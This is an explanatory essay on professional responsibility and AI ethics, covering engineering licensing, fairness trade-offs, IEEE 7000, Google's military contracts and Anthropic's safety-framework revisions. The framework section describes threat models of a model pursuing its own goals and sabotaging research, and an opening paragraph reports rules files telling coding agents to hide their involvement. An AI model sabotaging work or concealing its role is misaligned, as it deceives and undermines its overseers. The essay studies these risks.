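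The files also differ on disclosure, as the professional societies do. Of 15 files with rules on crediting AI, six included instructions to leave out or remove signs of the agent's involvement. The study covers what programmers asked for, not what the agents did, so it doesn't show how often an agent stopped for approval. Nearly all the rules were written instructions, which an agent may fail to follow. Only a tiny part of the ethics-related files were settings and scripts, which can block an action automatically.

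### Responsible charge of a trained model

Responsible charge is harder to apply to the people who build a model than to an engineer or programmer who uses somebody else's AI. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* (2017) requires a professional engineer to take an active part in the work from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or supervise the people who make them. Reviewing documents after others have prepared them, without involvement in the design, does not meet this definition.

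People make many of the decisions behind a large language model, including what data to train it on, how large to make the network, what behaviour to reward, which tests and safeguards to use, and when to release it. California's regulation on responsible charge, *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 16 § 404.1*, lists comparable decisions for ordinary engineering projects, such as which alternatives to investigate and which design standards, methods and materials to use. A company could give one qualified person authority over all these decisions from the start of a training project. That person wouldn't have to make each one, since NSPE allows supervision.

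But nobody chooses the model's weights, which the training process adjusts automatically. AI developers usually can't explain a model's answer the way a structural engineer can explain a beam's depth. Nobody made some of the most important "engineering decisions", then, if NSPE's term includes whatever determines how the finished product behaves.

A defender of responsible charge could reply that engineers routinely answer for things they cannot fully predict. A foundation engineer does not know the position of every stone in the ground, and relies on soil samples, published standards and a margin of safety. The comparison helps, but engineers have long experience of how soil samples relate to a foundation's behaviour, and they have agreed on adequate margins. AI developers lack comparable experience and agreement, and their tests of a language model cover a small fraction of what users will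 ask.

One person could plausibly hold responsible charge of how a company trains, tests and releases a model. That person's seal would certify that they had directed the work properly, but it could not certify how the model will behave. A seal on bridge plans, by contrast, is meant to assure the public that the bridge will stand.

Companies that build products on another company's model can test the model, but they took no part in its design. An engineer at such a company could take responsible charge of the product around the model, including what the model may access and which of its outputs a person must check. Under NSPE's definition, the engineer could not take responsible charge of the model itself, however thoroughly they tested it.

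Some of NSPE's proposals have the same difficulty. In comments to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, NSPE asked that a licensed engineer or certified individual have authority to approve or reject an AI project's process and methodology. This fits responsible charge well if the person has that authority from the beginning. In comments to the White House budget office, NSPE recommended third-party verification with a professional engineer in responsible charge. An outside verifier who first sees the model when it is finished could be in charge only of the verification.

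### Arguments over licensing

In September 2023, NSPE adopted the position that people who design, develop or oversee AI systems with "a direct impact on public safety" should meet the same standards as licensed engineers (NSPE, 2023). A later version adds people who deploy such systems and refers to "Licensing AI engineers".

Neither version defines a direct impact. Software that controls a water treatment plant clearly has one. A general-purpose chatbot may have one only after a customer connects it to equipment, possibly without its developers' knowledge. A licence for AI engineers could also miss most of the people who train frontier models unless states end their industrial exemptions, as NSPE recommends in *Industrial Exemptions*.

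In a law review article, Sharma (2025) argues more broadly that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products, and that the profession should write technical and ethical standards and police itself. Sharma argues that government lacks the agility and expertise to deal with AI alone and sometimes gives in to industry, and that people who sue technology companies have had little success. Licensing would apply earlier, while engineers are still designing the product.

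Computing societies were already debating whether to license software engineers in the late 1990s. In June 1998 the Texas licensing board voted to recognise software engineering as a discipline it would license, according to Communications of the ACM's *Texas Licensing of Software Engineers*. It asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society to help define the exams. ACM's council voted in May 1999 to oppose licensing "at this time", calling it premature and ineffective against poor software quality. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it believed the committee had become too closely associated with licensing, Communications of the ACM reports.

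The council's main reason, given in *Not Now, Not Like This* in Communications of the ACM, was that it knew of no test that could assure the public that whoever passed would write safe programs. Software had no equivalent of building codes, and a licence would lead people to believe wrongly that the profession knew how to guarantee safety. The council also objected that the Texas scheme covered only consultants and left out employees of the companies that made safety-critical systems. Some members suspected a financial motive, since bodies funded by licensing fees would see programmers as a growing market. Another objection was that candidates would have to pass exams on topics such as fluid mechanics, which have little to do with software.

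Legislators could answer the objection about fluid mechanics by creating a separate licence for AI. The objection about consultants is an argument for a wider licence, and NSPE's proposal to end the exemptions would answer it. The main argument is harder to assess. ACM asked whether any exam could identify people whose programs would "never endanger the public", but no profession meets that standard. A medical licence shows that a doctor has reached a minimum level of knowledge and can lose the right to practise, but it doesn't guarantee that the doctor's patients will survive.

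An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, makes a similar comparison to answer the objection that AI standards aren't ready. Medicine and law also involve judgement and unforeseen circumstances, yet both have enforceable standards that developed from crude minimum requirements. This is a good reply to anyone who wants complete standards before licensing begins, but it does not show what the first exam for AI engineers should contain. An exam on securing a model's weights or designing a sound test seems feasible today, but nobody could yet examine candidates on how to guarantee a model's behaviour.

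Voluntary licensing attracted little interest. Academics at Rice University in Texas wrote in Communications of the ACM that no student had asked them about licensing in four years, and that it was "basically invisible" in the state's software industry. NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board nevertheless developed the national exam that ended in 2019, according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). The exam had only 81 candidates in its first five sittings, according to NCEES.

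These numbers are weak evidence against compulsory licensing, because most programmers could work without the licence and so had little reason to sit the exam. They do suggest that a voluntary licence for AI engineers would probably fail in the same way unless employers or customers began to demand it.

In the June 2026 newsletter of NCEES, its president, Elizabeth Beckett, asked how to design licensing from scratch today. She would consider new fields outside the present system, starting where the public faces a risk that the system does not address, but added that this "does not mean licensing everything". Beckett also suggested judging competence partly by portfolios of work and verified project experience. For AI engineers, this evidence might be more informative than a written exam because their methods change so quickly.

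Other proposals would change what a credential means or who bears the responsibility. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) suggests a credential that would make its holder strictly liable for any AI output they sign, even if they had taken every reasonable care. Unlike responsible charge, strict liability would not depend on how the engineer directed the work. It would give signers a strong reason to check the output, but few individuals could afford the damages if they signed for a model with millions of users.

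*Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, an opinion piece from CLEAR, an association for professional regulators, considers AI systems that give individual advice on law, medicine or finance. It rejects licensing the algorithm and proposes making the organisations that develop the AI responsible. A company can pay damages that no employee could, and a court would not need to find one engineer who had directed the whole project.

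## AI ethics principles and the attempts to make them usable

Around 2016, many companies, governments and expert groups began publishing ethical principles for AI, and researchers soon began counting these documents.

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents containing principles or guidelines for ethical AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19, government agencies 18, and professional associations and scientific societies only seven. The United States and Britain together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country had a document of its own in the collection. Only three documents were written mainly for developers or designers. Most of the others addressed several groups or the issuer's own staff and members.

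Jobin and her colleagues sorted the values in these documents into 11 groups of related terms, so that "liability", for example, counted as responsibility. Five groups appeared in more than half of the documents:

| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the things issuers meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explaining decisions; disclosing source code, data use or limitations |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | avoiding bias; a right to challenge decisions; wide access to AI's benefits |
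| Non-maleficence (not doing harm) | 60 | security; preventing discrimination or bodily injury |
| Responsibility | 60 | acting with integrity; settling who is legally liable |
| Privacy | 47 | data protection; data security; a link to personal freedom |

Sustainability appeared in 14 documents and solidarity in six. No value appeared in all 84.

The counts measure how often issuers used similar words, not how far they agreed. Companies mostly proposed technical solutions to make AI more transparent, whereas data protection offices and non-profit organisations wanted audits. Jobin and colleagues also found conflicting recommendations. Some issuers wanted larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to combine with giving people more control over their own data.

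A later review, *Worldwide AI ethics* by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), covered more than twice as many documents. It drew 200 from 37 countries, using two public repositories and web searches in five languages. Publication peaked in 2018, when 61 of the documents came out. The most common values were much the same as before, except that reliability and safety, mentioned in 78% of documents, joined the top five. The researchers sorted the values into 17 groups, but the number depends heavily on how a reviewer groups them. A table in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists earlier reviews that found between three and ten shared principles.

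Corrêa and colleagues found that about 98% of the documents offered guidelines with no legal force, and only 2% included practical tools, such as a self-assessment survey or a program for reducing bias. Even among the government documents, fewer than one in five proposed binding rules. Definitions of the principles also varied. In one policy paper, fairness meant that AI should provide economic opportunities for everyone, while in a set of principles from New Zealand it meant that AI systems should not unjustly harm people.

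### Two measures of fairness

Developers can disagree about fairness even on a single, narrow task. Suppose a team is building a program that labels criminal defendants as high-risk if they seem likely to reoffend, and wants it to treat two groups fairly. Team members might propose two reasonable standards. The first is that the label should be equally reliable in both groups, so that a judge can read it the same way for any defendant. The second is that people who will not reoffend should face the same risk of being wrongly labelled in either group.

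Now suppose that each group has 1,000 people, and that 500 people in Group A will reoffend but only 200 in Group B. The program performs like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| Share of high-risk labels that are correct | 400 of 500 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
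| Share of reoffenders the program misses | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The program is fair by the first measure, since the label is correct 80% of the time in both groups, but unfair by the second, because a harmless person in Group A is four times as likely to get the label as one in the other group.

The team can't fix this by tuning the program more carefully. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula that connects these quantities:

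false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk labels that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled high-risk, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders the label misses. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for Group B. If p differs between the groups but PPV is the same, the groups cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

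The team could still equalise the rate of wrong labels in two ways, but each has a drawback. It could have the program label fewer people in Group A, so that only 25 of the 500 non-reoffenders get the label. To keep the label 80% reliable, the program could then catch only 100 of Group A's 500 reoffenders and would miss the other 400. Or the team could have the program label more people in Group B, until it wrongly labelled 20% of the non-reoffenders, as in Group A. Even if it then caught every reoffender in Group B, the label would be correct only 56% of the time, against 80% in Group A.

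This happened with COMPAS, a commercial risk tool used in American courts. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. The news organisation ProPublica called the tool biased because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white defendants. Chouldechova puts these error rates at 45% and 23%. The tool's defenders answered, also correctly, that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for both races.

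Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version of this result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three conditions: scores mean the same thing in each group, people who reoffend have the same average score across groups, and so do people who don't. A method can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. The theorem also applies to human judges who assign such scores.

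A commitment to fairness still gives the team a reason to compare the groups and to reject a program that is needlessly worse for one of them. But to choose between the two measures, the team needs to know how the label will be used. Chouldechova points out that some risk tools lead to harsher penalties, so a wrong label harms the person who receives it, while others help officials decide who gets support.

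### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, the philosopher Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI principles share the usual weakness of general codes, which is that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" hide disagreement until somebody has to build something. Doctors also work with abstract principles, and the AI lists resemble the four classic ones of medical ethics: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Mittelstadt argues that these work in medicine because it has four things that AI development lacks.

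One difference between medicine and AI development is that doctors share a common aim, backed by a duty to the people they serve. They are supposed to promote the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. AI developers have no patients and work for companies whose duties are to shareholders. The people their systems judge may not even be customers. Mittelstadt considers the objection that hospitals and drug companies need money too, and replies that strict regulation keeps them from putting profit ahead of patients.

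Engineering provides a better objection, because it shows that a profession can have a common aim without having patients. The paramount clause gives bridge engineers such an aim, and ACM and IEEE have adopted similar wording. But nobody has to accept ACM's code to train a model, and developers' employers have not accepted it. Mittelstadt's point therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that AI developers have a common aim available to them but few are obliged to share it.

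AI development also lacks a professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code in 1847 and has revised it into a detailed guide to particular practices. Much of medical ethics came out of atrocities and scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American research rules of the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers have no comparable record of cases. They may never see the people their decisions affect, and often nobody can trace a failure to one person's choice.

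This has changed little since 2019, although engineering bodies have begun to issue rulings and guidance for engineers who use AI. It may be too early to expect much, since medicine took a century to get from its first American code to the Nuremberg Code. But that comparison is not reassuring, because medicine learned largely from the harm it did to people.

Mittelstadt's third gap is the lack of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and institutional policies, so doctors seldom have to work out a treatment directly from a principle like "do good". Methods for building values into software existed in 2019, but researchers had tried them mainly in universities, and companies could drop them when they cost too much.

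The field has moved furthest on this point. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposed that a company's internal auditors check each system against the company's declared principles before release. *Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) builds assessments and recommendations on the 17 principles from the 200-document review. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development now keeps a catalogue of such tools and of trust marks. But *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026), which studies that catalogue, describes the gap between principles and practice as widely acknowledged. Mittelstadt's standard was "proven", and a tool's presence in a catalogue doesn't prove that it works. An auditor checking the program for defendants against a promise to "be fair" would also have to ask which measure of fairness the company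 meant.

Finally, AI development lacks accountability. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the right to practise, whereas most AI developers still have no licence that could be revoked. The law has changed more than professional discipline has. Corrêa and colleagues cite a count showing that AI-related bills rose from one in 2016 to 18 in 2021, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets regulators fine companies. These laws mostly bind companies, so they add some accountability without making AI development a profession.

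Two replies address the argument as a whole. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* grants that principles are vague but suggests using them as a "North Star" until more formal standards exist, because an auditor needs something to audit against. Corrêa and colleagues see the recurring values as a guide to what future laws should protect. Neither reply really contradicts Mittelstadt, who claims that principles are not enough "alone". He disagrees with more hopeful writers about what happens in the meantime. He thinks a company that signs a vague code gains trust without giving anything up, and gives politicians a reason to delay regulation.

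Mittelstadt's proposals include licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition, and paying more attention to the ethics of organisations and their business models. The safety frameworks of frontier AI companies partly fit the second proposal, since the company makes the promise rather than individual developers.

### IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd

IEEE 7000, a standard for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system, is the most developed attempt to give engineers a method. A working group wrote it between 2016 and 2021, and the IEEE Standards Association lists as active a 2022 version issued jointly with two international standards bodies. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) explain how the standard works in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*. Theirs is an insider's account, because Spiekermann was vice-chair of the standard throughout its development.

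A company that adopts IEEE 7000 first commits time, money and its leaders' support, and appoints a "Value Lead" who knows both ethics and system development. The team then puts three questions, each from a school of moral philosophy, to the people the system will affect. What good and harm would the system do if many people used it? How would it affect their character in the long run? Which principles that the team holds and would want society to keep does it affect? In three case studies, each person named 16 to 19 values on average. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could violate a value and 63 values it could promote.

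The team groups these answers under a few core values and adds anything that the law or the philosophical literature includes but nobody mentioned. Executives and representatives of the people affected rank the core values. The team then turns each value into requirements. If somebody mentioned informed consent, for instance, the team might group it under privacy and require that users can consent easily, based on information that is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". The team records the requirement in a register, preferably with a testable threshold, such as nine out of ten test users correctly stating what data the product collects. Some requirements concern things other than software, because an app that lets shoppers call for help is useless if the shop has too few staff.

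Spiekermann and Winkler warn against starting from a ready-made list of principles. Their students analysed a system that tracked elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group read such a list and decided that privacy was the main issue. Another skipped the list and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly and minded the tracking less if they got it. The company still has to consider existing laws and guidelines, including such lists, at the later ranking stage. Spiekermann and Winkler expect this to move privacy up again, at least far enough to keep the system legal.

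IEEE 7000 thus answers part of Mittelstadt's complaint, because its process turns a value into a requirement that a tester can check. It does not settle the dispute about the program for defendants. The scope note in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) states that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy. Ranking the core values wouldn't help either, because both sides of the dispute are defending the same value. The process would at least require the team to write down which measure it chose, so critics could challenge that specific choice.

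There is little evidence of the standard's use. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) tested the underlying method in four case studies, including the telemedicine start-up. IEEE Europe's *IEEE 7000 in practice* is an interview with msg Plaut, an Austrian consultancy that used the standard in workshops for a client in education that wanted business software with an AI assistant. The consultancy reports that the workshops uncovered risks early and built trust with the client's works council, which represents employees. The interview gives no example of a feature that the team changed or dropped as a result, and the consultancy has an interest in praising a method it offers to clients.

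IEEE also runs CertifAIEd, a certification programme for people and organisations. According to IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™*, its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy, which also appear in the lists of principles. Assessment by an outsider is clearly better than a company judging itself. But certification is voluntary, and there seems to be no published study of whether certified systems are any better for the people they affect.

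### Google and military AI

Companies can also make a principle usable by naming something they will not do. Google did this in 2018, after its employees protested.

In 2017, the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. The public learned in March 2018 that Google was supplying technology for the project. Several thousand employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. In early June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract.

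A few days later Pichai published Google's AI principles. They consisted of seven general objectives, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The excluded applications included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Pichai added that Google would continue working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity and training.

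Google decided to end its work on Maven before it published its principles, so they did not cause that decision. The staff protest led to both the decision and the principles. It is also unclear whether the weapons exclusion would have ruled Maven out, since software that analyses drone footage is not itself a weapon. Mittelstadt found "some cause for hope" in protests at Google but thought it unacceptable for the public to have to rely on them, since employees who put the public first often suffer serious personal consequences.

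On 4 February 2025 Google removed all four exclusions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the change in a blog post. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. They wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Google replaced the exclusions with a promise of human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

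On 1 May 2026 the US government named Google among eight companies with agreements on the use of AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese summary of a BBC investigation, reports that the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. On a plain reading, these terms permit weapons work as long as there is human oversight, an exception that Google's 2018 exclusion did not contain.

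Some staff objected again, but this time they did not stop the contract. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, left in October over the company's military contracts. She told the BBC that she had lost faith in Google's loyalty to its stated values. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, another former DeepMind employee, describes trying to stop the deal from inside and quotes Hassabis as insisting that the AI principles "haven't changed". They have plainly changed since 2018, though they may not have changed since the 2025 version.

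Google defends such contracts by saying that it reviews them against its AI principles and acceptable use policy. Another argument is that if Google refused, the Pentagon would buy from a less careful company, and seven others had signed. This argument is strongest if Google's care still makes a difference after the sale. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned from DeepMind in the same month as Liguori, doubts that it does. According to 王, he told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control or veto the Pentagon's use of its AI, and seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was deploying it. If he is right, Google may be unable to check whether the human oversight it promised exists on the networks where its AI is used.

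## How the safety frameworks of frontier AI companies work

Google's 2018 exclusions depended on how customers used its AI, which Google may be unable to see. A safety framework instead bases a company's duties on what a model can do, which the company can test before release. By early 2026, eleven other companies had followed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy with similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

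### An if-then commitment, step by step

The company first names a severe harm and a way a model could cause it. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, AI does so much of the AI research that models improve faster than anyone can check them for new dangers. In a related scenario, a model working inside the company pursues goals of its own and sabotages the research.

The company then sets a capability threshold. Until February 2026, Anthropic's next threshold for AI research, AI R&D-4, was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic".

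Next, employees test the model. A test only shows what the testers managed to get the model to do, so Anthropic expected them to try about as hard as a real attacker would. From 2024, Anthropic did not prescribe particular tests but required staff to argue, from whatever evidence was most informative, that the model was still far enough from the threshold.

Somebody then has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced it had concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

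If the model has crossed the threshold, the company must apply the safeguards it promised. For AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals (goals its developers did not intend) and explaining how it had reduced them. Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, so it did not have to write one. It instead published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than the earlier Opus 4.5. The two documents have similar content, so a wrong decision about the threshold would have mattered less than if Anthropic had published neither.

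Finally, the company approves the release or delays it until the safeguards are ready. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make this decision. Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, checked some of this reasoning by reviewing an unredacted copy of the sabotage report. It also reviewed a later report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be correct, but the weakness was in the step where the company has to show that a model is safe enough.

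Anthropic had handled similar doubts about biological weapons differently, by applying the safeguards as a precaution. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic (2026) called this a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the next version of its policy.

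A company in this zone may be tempted to decide that its model has not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has reached a threshold when doing so would trigger very costly safeguards, or even a pause. Anthropic introduced its biological safeguards at what it called reasonable cost. No published evidence shows that cost influenced the decision on Opus 4.6, but cost can more easily influence a more subjective assessment.

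### The Responsible Scaling Policy before 2026

The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a name based on laboratory biosafety levels. ASL-3 was for models that could help people make dangerous weapons, and required stricter measures against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, planning to add the details as it learned more.

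In the policy, Anthropic also committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this pause commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

Anthropic has since revised the policy eight times. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records these main changes:

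| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version, with safety levels and the pause commitment |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI research; replaces fixed tests with an argument that the model is far from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below |
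| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
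| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a Risk Report |

Version 3.4 was still in force in December 2026.

Two of Anthropic's 2025 revisions relaxed a requirement shortly before it would have applied. In March, Anthropic dropped its promise to have tests for the next level ready by the time it first used the ASL-3 safeguards, because dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In May, the month it first used those safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. Both reasons are plausible, but the timing supports Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic changed some requirements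 when they became inconvenient.

The pause commitment had an exception from the start. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. A footnote in Version 2.0 made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reason was that Anthropic's own model would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund call the footnote an "escape clause" and conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional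 in principle.

### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had made that decision.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training or release | No general promise to pause |
| Future safeguards | Higher tiers, only partly defined | No higher tiers; developers should make a "strong argument" for safety |
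| Protecting weights from state-backed thieves | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| AI research | AI R&D-4, then a higher threshold for "dramatic acceleration" | One threshold, close to the old higher one |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports on overall risk, every three to six months |
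| Future safety work | Set by the tiers | A public roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic still makes several commitments that apply regardless of what its competitors do. It must keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, maintain a channel for staff to report breaches anonymously, and commission an outside review, about once a year, of its compliance with the main procedures. These commitments are less demanding than a pause, and Anthropic already had the ASL-3 protections in place.

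A Risk Report must explain how dangerous Anthropic's models are with their safeguards in place, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. It also covers unreleased models that Anthropic uses internally, if they pose significantly greater risks. Anthropic may argue that going ahead is acceptable because other companies' models are already dangerous and its own add little to the danger. But if this argument plays a major role, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as well as from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since version 3.2, it must also arrange a review, public or private, whenever the Trust asks for one.

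The roadmap contains goals with target dates. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it built an automated system that achieved this in October, nearly three months early. Anthropic itself compared the system's results with the outsiders' results. If it misses a goal, it has to report the failure publicly but does not have to delay a model.

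Anthropic also made three promises that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that crosses the AI research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their protection. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

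Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one of these situations applies. It does not promise to delay in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards.

### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic justifies the rewrite by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer. If one pauses to improve its safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The one that paused also falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models or influence the rest of the industry. A pause by one careful company could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would persuade governments and other companies to act together, but the test results were too ambiguous to be persuasive, and American politics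 had turned towards competitiveness. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

This resembles the argument that if Google refused military contracts, a less careful company would take them. It depends on how far behind a pause would leave Anthropic, whether its competitors really are less careful, and whether they would act the same if Anthropic paused. Williams and Freund think a pause might have changed what competitors did, because giving up revenue shows that a company takes the danger seriously, which could have prompted others to act. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

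Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Mowshowitz accepts that the old policy may have been a mistake and credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the rules. But he argues that people had relied on the commitment when deciding whether to support the company. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants the company held accountable.

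Hubinger defends himself by saying he claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. The policy did allow for revision. Samuel Bowman, also of Anthropic, conceded that the company had misjudged how favourable politics would be by 2026.

The critics' objection still partly holds despite the escape clause, which applied when another developer crossed a threshold first and Anthropic's model would add little to the danger. Under version 3.0, Anthropic may cross a threshold first if a competitor might soon follow. Williams and Freund describe the same change as a lower starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could relax if others were careless, and now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

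Williams and Freund, who write for themselves rather than for GovAI, at first disliked the new policy but came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which it believed would be harmful. It could keep the promise and later use the escape clause, but it would then be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. The third option, which they consider the best, was to drop the promise openly and publish more about its reasoning.

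They still list serious concerns. A company that publicly reports an unacceptable risk and then releases the model will attract less attention than one that breaks a promise to pause. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the extra reporting. Anthropic also sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and it could easily have promised more, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

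### Measuring the new threshold

Anthropic revised its AI research threshold in April and July 2026, and by November the company was deciding whether it had crossed the threshold. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses it if AI progresses at double its earlier rate, automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

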